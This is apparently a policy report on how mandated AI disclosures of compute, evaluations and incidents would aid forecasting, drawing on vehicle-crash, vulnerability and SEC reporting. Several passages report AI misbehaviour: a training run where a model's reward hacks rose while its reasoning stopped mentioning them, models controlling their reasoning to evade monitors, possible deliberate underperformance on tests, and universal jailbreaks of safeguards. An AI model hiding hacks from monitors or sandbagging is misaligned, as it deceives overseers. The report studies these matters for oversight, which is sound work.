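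Disclosing how compute is split between pretraining and reinforcement learning would probably help most with ordinary forecasts of next year's models. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to pretrain a model and 1 unit for reinforcement learning, then multiplies the second figure by ten with each new model. The total goes from 101 to 110 to 200 to 1,100. The first two increases each less than double the total, but the third multiplies it by more than five. An outsider who knew that reinforcement learning took 1% of the total could expect more rapid gains from it, while one who knew that it took half could expect those gains to slow unless the developer's methods improved. Someone who saw only the pretraining loss would miss these gains.

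Rivals could use the same figure to plan their own training. To limit this, a law could require developers to report only whether reinforcement learning took less than 5% of a model's training compute, 5% to 25%, or more than 25%. These ranges would still distinguish the early part of the example from the later part.

Forecasts of what a freeze or cap would achieve depend more on how much compute goes to experiments. A cap on the size of training runs would severely restrict a developer that uses most of its compute for a few large runs, but one that uses most of it for thousands of small experiments could keep improving its algorithms. Figures on the compute used to run models are less useful here, but they would help outsiders estimate how widely people use AI and, if they separated out internal use, how much AI contributes to a developer's own research.

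Developers could manipulate the boundaries between these categories. Kaplan warns that, under a cap on pretraining loss, they might quietly move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage. They could change a published split the same way. Dean and Larsen consider their basic logging method too easy to cheat but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, the error could still be too large for some purposes. In the earlier example of a company with two activities, misclassifying 5.5% was enough to make the breakdown worse than the total.

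### Compute as a guide to risk

A common objection is that compute predicts risk poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. Kaplan considers total training compute a much worse guide to a model's capabilities than pretraining loss. Compute also doesn't measure a model's safeguards or how people will use it, so it would add little to a forecast of next year's incidents.

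This is a strong argument against judging a model's danger by its compute alone, but a weaker one against publishing the figure, because outsiders need it to work out how much algorithms have improved. If Anthropic had said nothing, many outsiders would still believe that its models required more than 10²⁶ operations.

Compute figures also help outsiders predict who else could build a dangerous model. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN worried that Anthropic's disclosure undermines international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough. How soon a smaller cluster could be enough depends on algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a tenth in about 15 months, compared with ten months if it improves 15-fold a year.

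Some forecasts can't be scored without compute figures. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) forecast that developers would release between 45 and 148 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Unless developers publish their compute, forecasters will have to score this forecast with more estimates, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that they could count some models that were below the threshold.

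## Evaluation results and capability forecasts

Compute figures help explain why models improve, but test results measure the improvement more directly, and outsiders can run many of the tests themselves. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Google's new flagship model scored 53 on the firm's intelligence index, equal to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous non-Flash model. Google was still rolling the model out to selected users and had not yet released it to the public.

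Users soon provide evidence of how a model performs in practice. On October 1, a day after Google unveiled Gemini 4, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance* (Schoon, 2026) covered a report that the model struggled in real-world use despite its high test scores. Google disputed the report. Once a model is out, a law requiring its developer to publish general test scores gives forecasters little information they couldn't soon get anyway.

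Outsiders can't test a model that a developer uses only internally. They also have trouble measuring dangerous capabilities in released models, because the models refuse many of the relevant questions and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have given a useful answer. Requiring developers to disclose evaluation results could therefore add much more information in these areas than on general ability.

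Test conditions also matter. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had the same score, but Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000. The number of attempts can matter even more when the task is dangerous. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A developer could truthfully publish either figure, and a reader who didn't know which it was could badly misjudge the danger.

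Developers also know more than outsiders about how their safeguards fail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found weaknesses including "universal jailbreaks", which get past a safeguard on almost any question, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. If developers had to publish how many hours testers took to find such a jailbreak in each round of testing, forecasters could track whether safeguards were improving as fast as models.

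### What a breakdown reveals

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often the company's coding agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

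The overall trend is hard to interpret because success rates differ by task type. Suppose researchers give agents equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks, and the overall success rate is 52%. If they then shift to 80% monitoring, the rate rises to 68% even though the agents are no better at either type of task. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so its figures do not isolate changes in capability. If OpenAI regularly published the success rate and number of tasks for each type, outsiders could hold the mix constant and see how much the agents had improved.

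The breakdown also matters for forecasting the pace of research. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), notes that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If a successful agent saves all of a person's time on a task and a failed one saves none, a project with 50 hours of monitoring and 50 hours of coding would still leave people 10.5 hours of monitoring and 37.5 hours of coding. Agents that monitored perfectly would cut the remaining work from 48 hours to 37.5, and after that only better coding would help. A forecaster would therefore mainly want to know how fast the 25% success rate on coding was rising.

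Readers also need to know how the results were measured. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 30 failed and 30 were uncertain, the published rate would be 57%, while the true rate could be from 40% to 70%. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also required at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so outsiders can't simply combine the two sets of figures into one trend.

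A breakdown can even reverse the meaning of a result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task properly. A passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) describes a small training run in which the model's written reasoning was visible to the grading process. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. Reported alone, that fall would have looked like a large improvement.

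If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have missed about four times as many hacks. A forecaster who saw only the 61% fall would have expected fewer problems, but the better forecast was more problems that were harder to detect.

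In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that pressure from the grading caused the change. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures may not apply to the models Google sells. Google published all of this voluntarily. The American laws require a summary of results, and a developer could write one that mentioned only the 61%.

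### How accurate AI forecasts have been

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks, including those from AI, without special access to AI developers. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

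Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than the forecasters had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. More detail about released models would probably not have prevented these errors, because developers were already publishing those models' scores on the tests. Forecasters might have done better with early results from models still in development.

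The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel. Its second round, in August and September 2025, surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (*Wave 2*, 2025). One question concerned the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help solve one by 2040. A full solution by AI would be easy to recognize, but people could disagree about whether its help with someone else's proof was substantial.

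Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders warn about. Part of the gap may arise because the leaders know what their unreleased models can do and outsiders don't. The leaders also have commercial reasons to expect a lot from AI, and the gap alone does not show which explanation matters more.

Experts' forecasts differed from one another by about as much as each expert's own uncertainty. Some of that disagreement concerns facts that developers could publish. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, the median forecasts for a hard programming test were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. If developers published their scores regularly, outsiders could see fairly soon which forecasts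 were closer.

Forecasting questions also need outcomes that everyone can recognize. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected its description of one question. The LEAP panel had been asked to predict how other people would later judge AI progress, rather than directly give the probability of an event. A mandated test score would give the panel a clearer outcome to forecast. The panel did not repeat a question from its first round until 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026), so there has been little chance to study how its members' forecasts change.

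### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The most direct research on how a test result would change a forecast concerns biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix problems with complex laboratory procedures.

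Information about safeguards mattered almost as much. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against jailbreaks and a legal requirement that sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. If a developer published only its model's capabilities, readers could not tell which estimate applied.

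Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. By April 2025, the institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%. These forecasters were wrong by at least five years about a capability that they thought would make an epidemic five times as likely. They learned of their mistake through independent testing, without any disclosure law.

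Outsiders made the opposite mistake about what people could do in a laboratory with AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected forecasts of the results of a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless type of virus used in research. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The table shows the share of novices that forecasters expected to complete all three tasks.

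| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the group with AI was five times too high. Superforecasters came closest, though the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

By then, AI's success on the virology test was already public. The trial's forecasters may not all have known about it, and no one surveyed a matched group who didn't know, so the comparison can't show whether the test score made their forecasts better or worse. But the comparison does show that people can underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still overestimate what those scores mean in practice. More detailed scores would mostly help with the first problem. To correct the second, developers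 would have to publish evidence from trials like Active Site's, or at least report how well their tests had predicted such results before.

The trial was also too small to settle the question. Its percentages correspond to about five successes among 76 novices without AI and four among 77 with it. The rough 95% range for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a 9-point decrease to a 6-point increase. That rules out the 15-point gap between the two median forecasts, but AI could still have nearly doubled the success rate. A developer that summarized a trial like this as "no significant uplift" would be correct, but readers would need the sample size to judge how reassuring the result is.

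### Changed forecasts and accurate ones

After they learned the trial's result, 65 of the forecasters gave new estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This shows that the evidence influenced people, but not that it made them more accurate. Both medians are so low that what happens in 2028 is unlikely to reveal which was more accurate. The estimates also moved closer together, but this could have happened even if the trial had taught the forecasters nothing, because they saw one another's estimates.

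Their forecasts for future trials would be easier to score. They expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. By contrast, *AI and biological risk* forecast that AI would be able to support novices in acquiring biological weapons by late 2025, but without a standard for how much support counts, people could argue indefinitely about whether that came true.

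The two surveys also suggest that people may not respond to a disclosure as they say they will. The first group said that AI success on the virology test would raise the risk to 1.5%. The second group's initial estimate was 0.3%, although AI had succeeded on the test months earlier. The groups were made up of different people, and the second group's question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Still, researchers should measure how forecasts change after a disclosure is published instead of asking people to predict their own response.

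The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, recently revised its forecasts by much more. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), all of the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

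This is a strong example of how far information about a developer's internal work can shift an informed outsider's forecast. Whether the new forecast is better depends on whether the estimate is right and how well it applies to other companies. OpenAI wrote in September that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of it. The companies may differ, or they may have measured different things. Outsiders could tell which if every developer had to report the same measure. It will at least be possible to score the new forecast by the end of 2027, provided no slowdown occurs.

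### Models that developers use internally

Unreleased models can also make outsiders misread a trend. Suppose the length of task that a developer's best model can complete doubles every four months, and the developer uses each model internally for six months before releasing it. Its best internal model can complete tasks almost three times as long as its best released model can. If the developer cuts the wait to two months, the public will see an extra doubling all at once. Outsiders might mistake this effect of the release policy for a sudden acceleration in AI.

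Charnock and colleagues point out that California's law and the European code both require some reporting about internal use but do not specify what developers should disclose. Their own proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if the company also sells it. For forecasters, the most useful items on their list are probably:

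- scores on a few public tests relevant to AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro
- the share of the company's internal AI use that goes to these models
- how long the models work without human steering, from seconds to days
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews

Developers would report the test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

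Companies have some reasonable objections to disclosure. Disclosing a shift of computing power toward internal use could reveal a company's strategy or push competitors to automate their own research faster. The tests are expensive and hard to run reliably, and the most capable models may score close to the maximum. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could delay publication, give rounded or normalized figures, and send sensitive details confidentially to regulators or other trusted parties. Publishing the scores seems feasible, since Anthropic released detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing the model.

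OpenAI argued in its September report that AI companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. OpenAI would presumably prefer to choose the measures itself, and a regulator would have to decide whether those measures are right for every company.

Reporting on a fixed schedule has advantages over reporting at release. Companies often rush to launch a model, so staff may write any document that the launch depends on quickly and badly. A regular report would also cover models that a company never releases. But a company may use a new model for weeks before the next report, and until then outsiders have to judge it by its predecessor. If capabilities double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 in 90 days. If they doubled every month, the factor would be eight, and a quarterly report could be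 badly out of date before the next one appeared.

The form of the report also matters. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that companies write risk reports instead of safety cases, which are developers' structured arguments that a system is safe. In a risk report, a company would compile the significant evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and questions for which it lacks evidence. It would not have to state how high the risk was. Independent reviewers would read the material that companies redact and say publicly whether it was important.

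The essay considers the objection that developers should have to prove their models are safe. A risk report with little in it might suggest that a company can proceed, while a failed safety case would suggest that it should stop. The essay argues that companies would write poor safety cases and proceed anyway, and that staff who have to argue for safety have less reason to look for danger. This may not settle who should bear the burden of proof, but a document that gathers evidence on both sides is clearly more useful for forecasting than one written to support a conclusion. With either format, a company can still decide not to investigate something.

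The full version of the proposal could take effect once AI made algorithmic progress at least 1.5 times as fast. One commenter asked how anyone would measure this and worried that companies could use the ambiguity to delay. Outsiders already struggle to separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute, so a fixed date would be easier to enforce.

### Selective results, coaching and sudden jumps

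A developer can mislead readers with accurate results if it chooses which ones to publish. Suppose a model's true score on a test of dangerous knowledge is 60%, and scores vary by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest score, the published figure will average about 54%. A competitor with an identical model that runs the test once will score 60% on average, so its model will look more dangerous. A rule could prevent this by requiring developers to report every run, or to register in advance how many they will do.

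Companies may also miss a danger because no one has written a test for it yet. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make it harder to monitor. Outsiders did not know this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet. A law that required developers to retest models still in wide use would catch some of the cases missed by a law that required results only at release.

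Regulators need some common tests so that outsiders can compare developers, but developers can train for any test they know about. One solution is to keep a second set of questions secret. If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 75% on secret ones of equal difficulty, training for the public questions probably explains much of the gap, and forecasters can rely on the lower figure. Secret questions do not help if a model recognizes that it is being tested and deliberately does worse. Google's safety report examines this possibility for its biology tests. A summary of results should state whether the developer checked for it.

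Even honest, comparable tests may give little warning of a sudden jump in capability. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher risk threshold for biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance.

Finer detail in evaluation results, such as success rates on individual steps, could sometimes help outsiders forecast capabilities. If a dangerous project has 20 independent, equally difficult steps that must all succeed, the chance of completing the project rises much more suddenly than the chance of completing any one step.

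| Success rate for each step | Success rate for the whole project |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer that published only a model's success rate on a whole multi-step project would report almost no danger at first and a great deal a few models later. If it also published the success rate for each step, outsiders could see its models approaching the point where the overall risk would rise quickly. But even a perfect breakdown of the old model's results would not warn them if a new training method raised the success rate on every step from 80% to 99% before the next report.

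## Incident reports and estimates of harm

Test results measure what a model can do, while incident reports record what has gone wrong in use. Outsiders can't read the level of risk straight from the number of reports, because the count depends on four things:

Reported incidents = exposure × true rate × share detected × share reported

Exposure is the amount of activity in which something could go wrong, such as miles driven or hours that AI agents work. The true rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure.

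Suppose a developer's agents work 10 million hours a year and cause ten incidents per million hours, or 100 in total. The developer detects 30% of them and reports all that it detects, so the state receives 30 reports. The next year it installs better monitoring and detects 60%. Reports double to 60, although the agents are as safe as before. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend would expect 120 reports in the third year, but even perfect monitoring would produce only 100.

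The number of reports can also stay the same while incidents become more frequent. If the true rate doubled while the share detected fell from 60% to 30%, the state would receive 60 reports in both years. Breaking those reports down by month or by model would not reveal the problem, because the state still would not know how much work the agents did or how well the developer monitored them.

### Twice as many software flaws

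The number of recorded software vulnerabilities, each given an identifier called a CVE, more than doubled in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by November 13, compared with another tracker's 48,150 for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the 2026 vulnerabilities with the help of AI. Much of the increase therefore comes from better detection of flaws that were already in the code.

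According to VulnCheck, attackers used about 1.4% of these flaws in the first half of 2026, and Cornelißen reports that the share was still near that level in November. If the number of recorded flaws doubles and the share stays at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

Over a longer period, the share of recorded flaws that are exploited has fallen. It was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, so exploited flaws have increased more slowly than recorded ones. Estimates of the difference vary. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) finds 45% more recorded flaws but only 10% more exploited ones in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. Researchers at Cisco Talos found that recorded flaws rose 105% and exploited ones 37% over a year, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws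 Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026), so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

One problem with the ratio is that it divides the number of flaws first exploited in a period by the number published in that period, even though many of the exploited flaws were published earlier. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, doesn't calculate the ratio, partly because more organizations can now issue identifiers for flaws, which raises the count of published flaws but not of exploited ones. Garrity avoids some of these problems by counting only flaws exploited within a fixed time after publication. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025.

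Anyone who saw only the total might have forecast twice as many attacks. The separate record of exploited flaws led to a much better estimate, so the breakdown by outcome clearly helped. That estimate may still prove too optimistic, because evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw is published.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The closest existing model for AI incident reporting is an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Since 2021, the order has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, or driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash may have to be reported if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing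 General Order 2021-01* (2025), fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, so companies have a strong reason to report the crashes they know about.

The public learns much more from this order than it will from California's anonymized summary of AI incidents. Every month, NHTSA publishes a file that names the company and gives the vehicle's model, the month of the crash, the road conditions, what the vehicle hit and a written narrative. Companies can ask to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These are some of the most useful fields for working out what caused a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be secret. Lambert's *Tesla confirms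 Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) describes a case in which Tesla reported that its driver assistance was engaged when a car crossed a median and killed a man, but redacted details.

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had 236 driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, the most in any month so far, four of them fatal. Outsiders can't tell whether the system became more dangerous or people used it more, because they don't know how many miles Teslas drove with it on.

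Companies also differ in how many incidents they detect. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. Consumer Reports notes that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks afterward, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted the company a month afterward. The duty to report begins only when a company receives notice of a crash, so a company that collects less data has less to report. The state AI laws have the same weakness, because their deadlines run from when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies to look for crashes if they have the technical ability.

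In June 2025 NHTSA narrowed the order. It dropped most duplicate reports and many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car, and it stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they had no crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the paperwork now takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. But the changes made forecasting harder, because counts from before and after them are not comparable. When a company files nothing, readers can also no longer tell whether it had no crashes that month or failed to report them.

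Such a break can do more damage than ordinary gaps in the data. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies of collisions with animals. In one, researchers deleted records at random, and their statistical conclusions held up until about 70% of the records were missing. In the other, a policy change in North Dakota cut the recorded collisions so sharply that too few remained to analyse.

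Several organizations asked NHTSA to collect more data, but in May 2026 it declined to add mileage or near misses. It said that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can request mileage when it investigates. This is reasonable for a regulator with investigative powers, but it doesn't help outsiders, who lack those powers.

### What researchers learned from the crash data

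The most informative result came from combining the mandatory reports with mileage that Waymo published voluntarily. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a group funded by insurers, examined 736 public-road crashes in which the automation was engaged. They judged that only 22% were serious enough that a human driver would have had to report them to the police, according to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo accounted for 89 of these and Cruise for 50, but the researchers had mileage only for Waymo, so they could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise.

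Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only 555,000 miles. At its overall rate, Waymo would have had less than one crash over that distance, so two or three would be enough to make its Austin rate look high. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that the researchers also concluded that the federal monitoring system could not keep track of a large expansion of the technology.

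Outsiders have been able to do more where a government collected mileage as well as crash reports. California's utilities regulator received mileage reports from both Waymo and Cruise, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined them with crash reports to calculate each company's crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Comparing these rates still requires care because, as Lin, Guo and colleagues point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), companies may drive on different roads, in different conditions, and record different events.

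Reports without mileage can still show what kinds of crashes occur. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used the federal files to compare the mix of crash types with a national sample of human crashes. In the more serious rear-end collisions, automated vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas for human-driven vehicles the two were equally common. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of crashes for automated vehicles than for human-driven ones. A forecaster could use these differences to predict which types of crash will be common as fleets grow, but not how many crashes there will be.

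Jang's study also shows why fixed fields are more reliable than a company's own description. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from the companies' narratives and checked its answers against the other fields. In at least 46% of crashes where the form named a police agency, the narrative did not mention the police. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the narratives.

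Fixed fields have to mean the same thing for every company, however. When no one was driving, Waymo entered "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. When Jang selected only the crashes marked "None", 455 of the 456 were Waymo's. Severity was hard to compare for a similar reason. Operators often tow a self-driving car after even slight damage because it can't resume driving by itself, so a tow is a less reliable sign of a serious crash for self-driving cars than for other cars.

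These studies did not test whether their estimates of past crash rates improved forecasts of later crashes. But forecasters need a rate to start from, and the studies could estimate one only where someone had published the exposure.

### Cyber filings and aviation reports

Since late 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) argues that companies now disclose incidents sooner and in a more comparable form under the rule, but it gives no measurements of the improvement.

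Many of the early filings were vague. A company would report that someone had gained unauthorized access to its systems, but that it was still investigating and did not yet know whether the incident would affect its finances. Some companies also filed before deciding whether an incident was material. In May 2024, SEC official Erik Gerding encouraged them to use a different section of the form for such cases. This made the cyber section more meaningful, but anyone counting only that section's filings could easily mistake the change for a drop in attacks.

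Vagueness is hard to avoid when a company has to report within days, so a second report is at least as important as the first. The SEC requires companies to amend a filing when they learn facts about an incident's impact that were missing from the original. An AI law could require a brief early warning, then a detailed account a few months later.

The materiality test is less suitable for AI because an incident could seriously harm outsiders while barely affecting the developer's share price. The test also depends on the company's size, so a $20 million loss might be material for a small company but not for one worth $1 trillion. The Social Science Research Council proposes adding an AI section to the same SEC form, with reporting again triggered by an incident's effect on the company. It found 7,856 AI-related filings between November 2022 and September 2025, nearly all about commercial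 matters such as partnerships and financial results. A new section would probably produce more reports about safety, but they would measure harm to shareholders better than harm to the public.

Aviation has a confidential reporting system that also covers events in which no one was hurt. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and other workers. It removes their names before publishing the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalize people for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. People can trust the system more easily because NASA is not the regulator.

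The system has produced a lot of information about causes, but NASA cautions against using the totals to estimate how common a problem is. Reporting is voluntary, so no one knows what share of near misses it captures, and a publicized accident can prompt many reports about the same hazard. In the formula, confidentiality raises the share of incidents that people report, but that share remains unknown. Outsiders could learn about new ways that models fail from a similar system for AI workers, but mandatory reports with exposure figures would be better for estimating rates.

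### Counting AI incidents

Public databases of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, rely mainly on news reports. They provide useful examples, but their totals rise when journalists become more interested in AI. They also miss most incidents inside companies, attacks that safeguards stopped, and harms too small or too widely spread to make the news. Nobody can use them to calculate how often incidents occur per use, because developers don't publish how much people use each system for each purpose. Lawsuits are another partial record. The Social Science Research Council cites one tracker with 92 AI cases in the United States and another with about 500 worldwide, but people sue only if they know AI harmed them and can afford a lawyer.

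The state reports should eventually fill some of these gaps. California's first public summary is due from January 2027. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect serious AI incidents to become more frequent and consequential, and they urge the state to make sure that developers report enough information about each one. They also note that California still has to decide how to triage the reports. That decision will affect what forecasters can learn, because the published count will be lower if officials discard doubtful reports.

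If the first summary contains no incidents, that could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers did not detect serious incidents, or that the incidents fell outside the law's narrow definition, as the breach of Hugging Face did. The state could reduce this ambiguity without naming anyone by publishing how many developers the law covered, how many reports the state received, and how many of those it judged to meet the definition. It could also ask developers with no incidents to confirm this every quarter, as NHTSA used to do every month.

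Chance will strongly affect incident counts while they are small. If California counts five incidents in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the expected yearly number under the same conditions is about 1.6 to 11.7, assuming incidents are independent. An increase from five to nine the next year would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

### What a clean record says about catastrophe

A record without catastrophes provides even less information about how likely one is. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in each period is p, and none occurs in n independent periods. The probability of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that the record does not exclude with 95% confidence:

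(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n. If five developers operate for four quarters without a catastrophe, that is 20 developer-quarters, and the upper bound is about 3/20, or 15% a quarter for each developer. It was already clear without a year of data that the risk was lower than that. To bring the bound down to 0.25% a quarter, or about 1% a year, the five developers would have to go 60 years without a catastrophe.

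Publishing the data more often does not lower the bound. Sixty developer-months without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 5% a month, which is again about 15% a quarter. The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant, so a year without a catastrophe is weaker evidence about next year's risk if next year's models are much more capable.

Self-driving cars have the same problem with severe crashes, despite far more exposure. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) cautions that, with 6.1 million miles of driving, zero or low counts of severe events "only provide performance bounds". If a fleet had no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be about 49 per 100 million miles. That is roughly 40 times the death rate on American roads as a whole, which is about 1.2 per 100 million miles. The fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles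 without a fatal crash to lower the bound to the national rate.

### Near misses

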